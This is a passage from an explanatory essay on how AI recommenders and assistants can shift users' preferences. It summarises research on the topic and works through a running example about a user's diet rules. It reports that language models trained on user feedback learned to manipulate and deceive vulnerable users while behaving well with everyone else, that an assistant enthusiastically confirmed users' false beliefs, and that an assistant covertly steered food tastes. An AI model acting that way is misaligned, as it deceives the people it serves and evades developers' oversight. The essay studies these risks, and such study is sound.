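The experiment tested this on simulated users, whose true preferences were known. These users were more predictable when they had certain preferences, so a recommender could increase engagement by steering them toward those preferences. The table shows total engagement measured against each set of preferences.

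| Recommender | Current preferences | Original preferences | Preferences under random content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looks one step ahead, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Plans ahead, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Plans ahead, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Without a penalty, the recommender that planned ahead got the most engagement, but its content had no value by the users' original preferences. The penalty cut engagement by 30% and kept users much closer to those preferences. The short-sighted recommender also changed its users' preferences, though less.

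Some of the improvement is to be expected, since the penalised recommender was trained on the scores in the last two columns. The learned model also overestimated the unpenalised recommender, giving its three scores a sum of 8.91 instead of 6.33. A real developer would have only the learned model and so would have underestimated the problem, although the model still ranked the penalised recommender higher. The method can also penalise welcome changes. For example, a recommender could lose points for helping someone discover jazz if a random selection wouldn't have.

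Later work studied chatbots rather than feeds. Williams and Carroll (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained language models on feedback from simulated users, and the models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive for approval. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the models learned to identify and manipulate those users while behaving appropriately with everyone else, so a developer who looked at average behaviour could easily miss the problem.

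*Constructive Alignment* proposes an influence budget. At each step, a developer would estimate the distance between the person's expected preferences with the AI and under the baseline. The budget limits both each distance and their total. The proposal is still a sketch, and the formula has two weaknesses. A lasting change uses up the budget at every step, even if the person is glad of it. Because the formula compares averages, it could also register no influence from an AI that was equally likely to push someone to either political extreme.

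### Evidence from a deployed assistant

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for harmful influence in 1.5 million conversations with Claude from December 2025. After a first screening, a language model rated each conversation for its potential to disempower the user by distorting their beliefs about reality, replacing their value judgments with the AI's, or leading them to act against their values. The researchers mostly measured potential because a transcript rarely shows what someone values.

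Severe potential was rare. The most common of the three kinds, severe potential to distort beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations. But at that rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such conversations daily. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, compared with under 1% of those about software.

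In many of the worst cases, users looked for confirmation of a belief, such as that their relatives were plotting against them, and the assistant enthusiastically confirmed it. Other users asked for the exact words to send to a partner or relative. Some sent the messages, regretted it, and told the assistant things like "it wasn't me".

The researchers found signs of actual harm to beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and to actions in 0.018%. They found no case of distorted value judgments, which are the closest of the three to a changed preference, but their method could detect one only if the user recognised the harm and mentioned it in the same conversation. Someone whose values had changed completely might feel no regret, because they would judge the change by their new values. Others might take years to notice.

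People also tended to like the conversations that worried the researchers. In a separate set of over 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received a thumbs-up more often than average. So did those in which the user seemed to have adopted a false belief. Approval was below average where there were signs of actual distortion of actions or value judgments, which often included regret. (The classifier had evidently flagged some cases of distorted value judgments in this set.)

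A system trained only on those thumb ratings could have an influence incentive. Developers also use other signals. Sharma and colleagues tested a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They had it choose among up to 32 answers to prompts designed to invite disempowering replies. It chose disempowering replies about as often as random selection would have, so it did little to encourage or discourage them.

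The study has no baseline, so it can't show how much influence Claude had. Someone who already suspected a plot might have become just as convinced without Claude.

### Eight weeks of covert argument

Random assignment provides a baseline for measuring an AI's influence on people's views. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave 3,160 registered voters a custom chatbot. After four weeks of ordinary use, one group was switched without their knowledge to a version that, for eight weeks, was instructed to argue against their view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject fitted naturally. A second group kept the ordinary chatbot, then had one conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against their view. A third group used only the ordinary chatbot and ended with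 a conversation about autumn.

Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. The covert argument shifted support for paying everyone $1,500 a month by about 1 percentage point, and the open conversation shifted it by about 21. The 95% confidence interval for the 1-point shift runs from −1.6 to 3.7, so the covert argument may not have changed support for that proposal.

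Much of the difficulty was finding an opportunity to bring up basic income. The chatbot did so in only 3.4% of the covert group's conversations, and 40% of the group never saw it mentioned, even though the researchers had added economic news and conversation starters to create more openings.

The rarity of the covert arguments doesn't fully explain their small effect. Among people who received the argument because of the covert instructions, the estimated effect was only 0.068 standard deviations. People whose usual topics gave the chatbot more openings to raise it weren't more persuaded. The covert mentions were also brief, with a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open one. Some of the effect may also have faded, because the researchers measured opinions straight after the open conversation but sometimes weeks after a covert one.

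People in the covert group were slightly more likely to think the chatbot was trying to persuade them and slightly less willing to keep using it, so a company that tried this might lose customers.

### Moved opinions and moved preferences

Supporting basic income is a preference, but the experiment measured only whether people said they supported it, and saying so required them to give up nothing. A person might also change their answer because the chatbot changed their beliefs about how the payments affect work, even though they still care about the same things. The experiment doesn't distinguish a change in beliefs from a change in what people care about.

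The study also doesn't show how long the 21-point shift would last. In a related test, the same team paid people to discuss social media with a chatbot that presented it favourably. The participants' opinions moved by 0.168 standard deviations, and about 60% of that change remained three weeks later.

The small covert effect doesn't show that Alice's tastes are safe from her assistant. She orders dinner through it every night, which gives it regular chances to influence them. It also affects what she eats, and people often come to like what they do. Velez and colleagues also changed only the chatbot's instructions, while influence incentives work through training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes studies in which training a model on whether it had convinced people made it more persuasive.

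*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) provides more direct evidence about what people want. In the main experiment, 2,028 British adults talked to an AI for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers adjusted the model's internal activity so that some people got a warm version that tried to build a relationship and others got a colder one.

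At first, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the gap was only 4 points. People with a warm version also felt sadder when conversations ended, by 6 points on average, and this gap grew over the month. They became more inclined to seek AI companionship in future, even as the warm version's appeal faded. The month of use had no measurable benefit for their psychological or social health. A developer who relied on first-day ratings would overestimate how much people would like the warm version later, much as a recommender that optimizes for immediate clicks overvalues clickbait.

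### When a system learns from its own effects

When an assistant influences someone and then learns from their choices, it can mistake its own influence for their preferences. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) points out that a user's next request may partly reflect the assistant's earlier replies, so repeated choices don't necessarily show an independent preference.

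An assistant can change what a user chooses even if the user's tastes stay the same. Suppose Alice likes salad and stew equally and orders whichever dish the assistant lists first. The assistant starts with one order of each on record. Every night it chooses which dish to list first at random, in proportion to the orders on record, so when the record shows three salads and one stew, salad has a 75% chance of being listed first. The share of salads eventually settles, but it is equally likely to settle anywhere from 0 to 100%. Half the time, one dish ends up with more than three quarters of the orders. At a share of three quarters, the Bradley-Terry formula would give that dish a lead of 1.1, although Alice has no preference.

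The assistant could correct this by choosing at random which dish comes first on some nights and learning only from those nights. Alice would then order each dish about half the time. But if eating so much salad had made her like it more, she would choose it more often on those nights too. The assistant would measure her preference correctly without learning that it had caused the preference.

Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, model a similar loop in the beliefs of many people. Each person makes noisy observations of some fact and tells an AI what they believe, and the AI sends back a summary of everyone's beliefs. People treat the summary as independent evidence, although it already includes their own opinion, so they count that opinion twice. Let n be the number of people, λ₁ the AI's trust in each of them and λ₂ their trust in the AI, where 1 means taking a reported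 belief at full value. The group never settles on the truth if

n × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1

Above this threshold, double-counted evidence grows exponentially while new observations arrive at a steady rate, so early errors become permanent. With 100 people, trust just above 0.1 on both sides is enough to cross the threshold. Alice and an assistant that learned only from her would reach the truth as long as each discounted the other's reports.

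The model is about facts, whereas a preference may have no correct value to return to. The researchers also examined real conversations with GPT models and found lasting drops in the diversity of ideas in users' messages after new versions came out. These drops fit the loop, but diversity rose in some cases, and a new version can also change who uses a chatbot and what they use it for. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* warns that widely used assistants could tie people to their past values in this way and slow change across society.

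### Teachers and therapists change people too

Influence can be welcome. People go to therapists to change how they think and what they want, and a literature teacher hopes to change what pupils enjoy reading. Carroll and colleagues note that influence may be the main reason to build an AI tutor or a therapy chatbot. *Constructive Alignment* adds that a baseline of no intervention is inadequate in cases such as addiction. An AI that kept a person close to how they would have developed without it might only preserve the addiction.

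This is a good objection to treating every departure from natural development as harm, but it doesn't excuse the burger pictures. Someone who sees a therapist has asked for help to change, knows what the sessions are for and can stop going, whereas Alice only asked for dinner. Professions with this kind of power also have rules about using it. Sharma and colleagues give the example of doctors, who affect what treatment patients can get and how patients understand their own health. Doctors are therefore trained in ethics and have a duty to respect patients' autonomy.

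Incentives also matter. An AI tutor trained to improve its pupils' results in an independent exam gains nothing by persuading them to aim lower. If it is trained to increase their satisfaction, lowering their ambitions might be the easiest way to succeed. Human professionals can have bad incentives too. For example, a therapist who charges by the session earns more from clients who feel they need another one.

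Suppose Alice asked her assistant in January to help her learn to like vegetables, and by June she loves them. The assistant has influenced her a great deal, and she got what she asked for. But if she has also lost interest in eating with her colleagues, whose favourite restaurant serves mostly steak, her January request didn't cover that change.

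## When should an assistant act on a changed wish, and when should it ask?

In January, Alice tells her assistant to refuse if she asks for a burger. In June, she asks for one. The assistant has to follow one of the two wishes or ask her about them. Researchers and philosophers have proposed several tests of whether a change is worth following, but most of these tests would also let an assistant overrule her based on what she "really" wants.

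### What would she want if she knew more?

One proposal is to follow what a person would want if they were better informed and had thought it through. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) gives the example of Fred, who asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, when the diamond is actually in box B. Handing him box A would follow his request but wouldn't get him the diamond. Yudkowsky wanted a powerful AI to apply this reasoning to humanity as a whole, by working out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wished to be.

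*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) calls informed preferences a partial solution. They help when a wish rests on a mistake, such as if Alice had misread her test results. But someone whose tastes drift, or who takes up a new way of life, may be no better informed than before, in which case more information doesn't help to choose between the old wish and the new one.

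The test also gives an assistant a lot of power, because the wiser Alice is imaginary and can't object. The philosopher Isaiah Berlin warned in *Two Concepts of Liberty* (1958) that rulers who believe they know what people's "real" selves want can ignore what people say and still claim to be acting for them.

It also isn't obvious what "wiser" means. Franklin and colleagues point out that the usual conditions, such as full information, no pressure and plenty of time, are themselves preferences about how to decide. Some people feel their true preferences come out when they are emotional. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) adds that preferences alone can't determine what counts as full information, so somebody has to supply that judgement from outside.

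Yudkowsky anticipated part of the problem. He used "distance" for how hard it would be for the present person to recognise the conclusion as their own. Fred is a short-distance case, because he would change his request as soon as he saw inside the boxes. But an assistant hardly needs to extrapolate in such cases, since it can tell Fred where the diamond is and let him choose. Similarly, as long as Alice is available, it is better to tell her the test results than to predict what she would say if she knew them.

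### Does she accept how she came to want it?

Franklin and colleagues distinguish two kinds of preference about preferences. A meta-preference is about what a person wants to prefer, as when someone may have racist instincts and wish they didn't. A preference-change preference is about how a person's preferences form. Someone could be glad to like jazz and still object to having picked up the taste from subliminal messages.

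The philosopher Ben Colburn argues that hidden influence undermines people's autonomy because it keeps them from correctly understanding why they want what they want. On his account, manipulation and induced addiction are unacceptable, while learning and deliberate work on one's own character are fine. The burger pictures that Alice's assistant showed her every Friday would probably be unacceptable. The assistant could check by telling her about the pictures and seeing whether she still wants burgers.

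Even with her answer, the assistant might not know what to do next. If she resents the pictures but still wants burgers, it should stop showing her the pictures, but refusing her the burgers would punish her for the assistant's misconduct. Many tastes that people would never give up began in ways they wouldn't have chosen, such as through piano lessons they hated as children. Like Bob, she would also be judging the process after it had changed her.

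Franklin and colleagues caution that a weak meta-preference shouldn't automatically override a strong ordinary preference. If Alice mildly wishes she cared less about food but badly wants the burger, the mild wish isn't a good enough reason to refuse it.

### Does it fit what matters to her?

Edelman and colleagues want AI systems to record people's values together with the reasons for them. Alice, for example, went on her diet to have the energy to keep up with her daughter, which a ranking of salad above burgers doesn't show. Once the assistant knows the reason, it can recognise some changes as improvements by her own standards. A new value may correct an error or omission in an old one. Alice's diet didn't take her colleagues into account, so "salad at home, anything when I'm with friends" might be an improvement. When two values conflict, a broader one may explain when each should come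 first, as respect for the listener can explain when to be honest and when to be tactful.

Researchers describe a method in which a language model interviews people about their values. One question was how ChatGPT should help a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. Some people first gave answers like "Don't do it, as it says in the Bible", but on reflection cared about whether the girl could consult mentors with more life experience. Participants then judged which values were wiser to follow in a given situation. In a representative sample of Americans, 89% thought both the process and its result were fair, even if their own value didn't win. This is encouraging evidence that people can agree on how a chatbot should behave, but it doesn't show that a system can tell growth from decline in one person's life.

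The test is also too demanding for small matters. Liking burgers is a taste, and Alice doesn't need a deeper reason for her dinner. An assistant that required one could dismiss any request that didn't fit its picture of her. Edelman and colleagues warn that a system trying to infer "true" values may project arbitrary interpretations onto people. But they think an assistant that just maximises what people express will reinforce impulses those people later reject.

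### What would a good assistant do?

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that an AI system should be held to the standards of its role rather than to Alice's preferences. In their view, a general-purpose assistant should behave as a good assistant would. Training already works this way to some extent. People who compare chatbot replies usually judge which is more helpful or truthful, and that may not be the reply they would want for themselves.

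On this view, a good assistant admits that it is unsure what the person wants and doesn't assume that a preference from one context holds in another. When a choice is hard, it helps the person understand the options without pretending to know which is best. It lets their values change through exploration, reflection or even drift, without manipulating or restricting them. It also considers other people, so it might try to talk someone out of a wish formed in anger.

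These standards rule out both showing Alice the burger pictures and hiding the Korean restaurant she might come to love. They are less useful for her June request. Respect for her autonomy favours ordering the burger, but Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also say that a person's values can take priority over an immediate request, which might favour refusing. The researchers think society should decide on the standards collectively, but developers currently write most of them.

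### Can the process be protected instead?

*Constructive Alignment* limits how an AI may change someone, rather than judging each new wish. The AI should keep to the influence budget and shouldn't create too much conflict between a person's short-term wants, goals, commitments and values. The limit on conflict could backfire, because an assistant could end the conflict between Alice's diet and her lunches by making her care less about her colleagues. Inner conflict is also one way people find out that something is wrong.

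The researchers say the person should also endorse what happened, but they judge this by the preferences the person has at the end, so Bob's case would pass this test. The influence budget would then have to protect him, along with a rule that factual errors affecting what he wants shouldn't, on average, get worse. The rule doesn't cover moral disagreements. The researchers leave open how to measure influence and error, and where to set the thresholds.

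The easiest limit to apply is that the less sure an AI is about what a person wants, the more it should keep their options open. This doesn't require a view about what the person should want. The paper also suggests stricter limits for systems with more influence, so an assistant that has arranged someone's meals and diary for years would need stricter limits than a recipe search.

It is safer to treat these tests as reasons to speak to Alice than as reasons to refuse her. If her wish seems to rest on a mistake, the assistant can correct it, and if its own conduct may have caused the wish, it can say so. When it still doesn't know whether the change is real, it has to weigh the harm of guessing wrong against the inconvenience of asking.

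### When a question is worth its cost

Say the assistant puts the probability that Alice has really given up her diet at 0.7. Ordering the burger if she hasn't costs 10, refusing it if she has costs 4, and asking her costs 1. The expected losses are

follow the new wish: 0.3 × 10 = 3

keep to the old wish: 0.7 × 4 = 2.8

ask: 1

The assistant should therefore ask. If it couldn't, it should keep to the old wish, even though the new one is probably real, because wrongly following the new wish would do more harm than wrongly keeping to the old one. If the probability that the new wish is real were 0.95, following it would have an expected loss of only 0.5, so the assistant should order the burger without asking.

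Eric Horvitz described this kind of calculation in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), for a program that read people's email and offered to schedule their meetings. The program did nothing, asked, or went ahead, depending on how likely the user was to want help.

The result depends heavily on whether the assistant can undo a mistake. In the last two rows of the table, the penalty for wrongly following the new wish changes first to 100 and then to 1.5.

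| Probability that the change is real | Follow | Keep to the old wish | Ask | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 3 | 2.8 | 1 | Ask |
| 0.95 | 0.5 | 3.8 | 1 | Follow |
| 0.95, and a mistake is permanent | 5 | 3.8 | 1 | Ask |
| 0.7, and a mistake is easy to undo | 0.45 | 2.8 | 1 | Follow |

An assistant that is 95% sure should therefore order the burger but check before cancelling a health insurance policy that Alice couldn't get back. Failing to act can also have permanent effects, as it would have with the job application that closed the next morning.

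Sometimes the assistant can do better by acting and saying so. It could place the order, tell Alice at once, and give her five minutes to cancel. If the message's annoyance counts as a loss of 0.3 and she would catch 80% of mistakes, the expected loss is 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.2 × 10 = 0.9, slightly less than from asking. But this works only if she reads her messages, because the assistant treats her silence as agreement.

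### The price of asking too often

Questions become more annoying with repetition. Suppose Alice doesn't mind the first one in a week, which costs 1, but the second costs 2 and the third costs 3. With the original costs of 10 and 4, the assistant should use these probabilities to decide:

| Cost of asking | Keep to the old wish | Ask | Follow the new wish |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Below 0.25 | 0.25 to 0.9 | Above 0.9 |
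| 2 | Below 0.5 | 0.5 to 0.8 | Above 0.8 |
| 3 | Below 0.71 | Never | Above 0.71 |

By the third question, the assistant should act on its best guess. It should save its questions for large decisions and recurring ones. If one answer settles the next 20 Friday dinners, asking once carries a penalty of 1, while guessing every time at 0.7 would carry a total penalty of 20 × 2.8 = 56.

Asking is less useful when the answer is unreliable, because the assistant may act on a wrong answer. If Alice is so tired that her reply is wrong 10% of the time, asking has an expected loss of 1.58 at a probability of 0.7. If she is wrong a third of the time, the loss rises to 2.93, and the assistant would do better to keep to the old wish and ask her another day.

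All of this also assumes that the assistant's probabilities are accurate, which is optimistic given how badly current models infer unstated changes. If an assistant is 95% confident in cases where only 70% of the changes are real, it will act without asking, and its average loss will be 3 instead of the 1 it would have lost by asking.

More basically, the calculation only addresses doubt about whether Alice has changed. If she clearly has, and the dispute is over whether her January self may still bind her, a more accurate probability won't help.

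### What developers tell their models

Askell and Carlsmith tell Claude to consider what a user is asking for, the goals behind the request, any unstated standards, and the user's autonomy and wellbeing. Autonomy covers decisions "within their own life and purview". For example, if a user wants a bug fixed in a way Claude disagrees with, Claude can voice its concerns but should try to fix it the user's way. What to have for dinner is surely that kind of decision, which is a reason to go with the burger.

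But Claude should also give weight to users' long-term flourishing without being paternalistic, and Alice's January instruction was her own decision too. Askell and Carlsmith apply a version of the informed-preference test to reliance on the AI, accepting reliance that the person would endorse on reflection. They want Claude to ask when a request is genuinely ambiguous, but they consider unnecessary check-ins on simple tasks a fault. They generally prefer good judgement to strict rules, so they leave much of the weighing to Claude.

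OpenAI relies more on a ranking of instructions, which its *Model Spec* (2025) calls the chain of command. Its *Model Release Notes* (2026) give the order adopted in September 2025, from highest authority to lowest: root, system, developer, user and guideline. Alice's instructions both come from the user, so they rank equally. For such cases, *On OpenAI’s Model Spec 2.0*, a commentary on the February 2025 version, lists two tie-breakers. Explicit instructions override implicit ones, and then later ones override earlier ones. Both of Alice's are explicit, so the later one, from June, would take priority.

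That is a sensible default, since people who give a new instruction usually mean it to replace the old one. But it works badly when the old instruction was about how to treat later ones. Alice wanted the assistant to refuse her later requests, which it can't do if each one cancels the refusal. OpenAI has revised the document several times since then. Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026) reports that the October 29, 2026 update gave clearer guidance on human intent, oversight, memory and personalization.

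The September 2025 revision also added two principles for AI agents. An agent should stay within the scope it has agreed with the user, explicitly or implicitly. It should also prefer reversible actions and disclose irreversible ones. This reduces the harm of wrongly following a wish, so the agent can act more often without asking.

### Asking a useful question

Some evidence suggests that people like assistants that ask more. In *CollabLLM*, Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to choose replies by their likely effect on the rest of the conversation, which encouraged it to ask what the user wanted. In a study of 201 people working on documents, the model increased satisfaction by 17.6% and reduced the time they spent by 10.4%. But someone who is happy to answer questions about a document may be less happy to hear that their diet seems to be slipping.

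Edelman and colleagues doubt that follow-up questions alone solve the problem. They argue that a system with no account of what a value is can't tell when it has an adequate answer. If the assistant asks Alice whether she still wants to eat healthily, she will probably say yes, which doesn't help it decide what to do about the burger. "Should I still refuse burgers when you're out with colleagues?" is a better question, because each answer leads to a different action.

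They also warn that in long conversations it becomes hard to tell what users would have said themselves from suggestions they accepted. If the assistant asks, "Shall I relax your diet, since you seem happier without it?" and Alice agrees, the new rule may be mostly the assistant's idea. The assistant should therefore word the question so that it favors neither answer. It should also keep checking her orders afterwards, because people tend to check an assistant's work less once it has asked them questions.

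### A memory she can correct

An assistant can also show Alice what it has recorded about her and let her edit it. Edelman and colleagues recommend representing values in a form that people can inspect and contest. Alice could then delete "refuses fast food" when it suits her, and the assistant wouldn't have to ask about it during dinner.

Alice may have little idea what the record contains, though. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026) examined 2,050 memories that ChatGPT had stored about 80 users and found that ChatGPT had created 96% of them without being asked. An editing screen won't help Alice if she doesn't know there is anything to edit, so the assistant should tell her when it records or changes something important.

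The assistant should record the reason along with the wish, as with Alice's preference for night shifts. For example, it could write "Alice asked me in January to refuse unhealthy food because of her cholesterol". When her next test shows normal cholesterol, she and the assistant can see that the reason may no longer apply. The entry should also show whether she stated the preference, the assistant inferred it, or she accepted a suggestion.

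The record could also influence her. Someone who keeps reading that they are "committed to healthy eating" may feel obliged to live up to it. Dated notes of what she said are less likely to have that effect than descriptions of her character.

### Alice's burger, step by step

It is seven o'clock on a Friday in June. Alice is about to meet her colleagues and asks for a burger. The January instruction is still on record. The assistant could proceed as follows:

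1. It separates tonight's order from the standing instruction. One burger does little harm, but dropping the instruction would affect every later meal.
2. It looks at how the request came about. Alice searched for the restaurant herself, she hasn't just finished a double shift, and she has eaten burgers with colleagues twice in the past two months. But the assistant also showed her burger pictures until May, so it puts the probability of a real change at only 0.7.
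3. It tells her anything relevant that she may not know. If she thinks her last cholesterol test was clean and it wasn't, she should hear that first. She should also hear about the pictures, though that can wait until she isn't on her way out.
4. It compares the losses. With the costs used above, asking is best.
5. It asks one question, such as "In January you asked me to refuse orders like this. Should I still do that, make an exception tonight, or drop the rule?" Mentioning an earlier choice can make people feel bound by it, but here the earlier instruction is what the question is about.
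6. It follows her answer, updates the record and shows her the change. It doesn't ask again next Friday unless something new happens.

If Alice says that burgers with colleagues are fine from now on, the assistant should order tonight's burger and narrow the rule. If she wants an exception only for tonight, it should order the burger and leave the rule unchanged. The assistant can follow either answer without deciding what she really wants.

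The difficult reply is "I know what I said, I'm exhausted, just order it." Alice had this situation in mind in January, so the assistant has a good reason to decline once and remind her why. It should also tell her that she can end the arrangement. If she then clearly says she wants to end it, the assistant should comply, because nothing she said in January gave it permission to argue with her indefinitely.

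The assistant could have avoided most of this by asking Alice in January, when she was calm and thinking about the problem, what it should do if she changed her mind. She might have said that cancelling the rule should take effect the next morning, or that the rule didn't apply to meals with colleagues.
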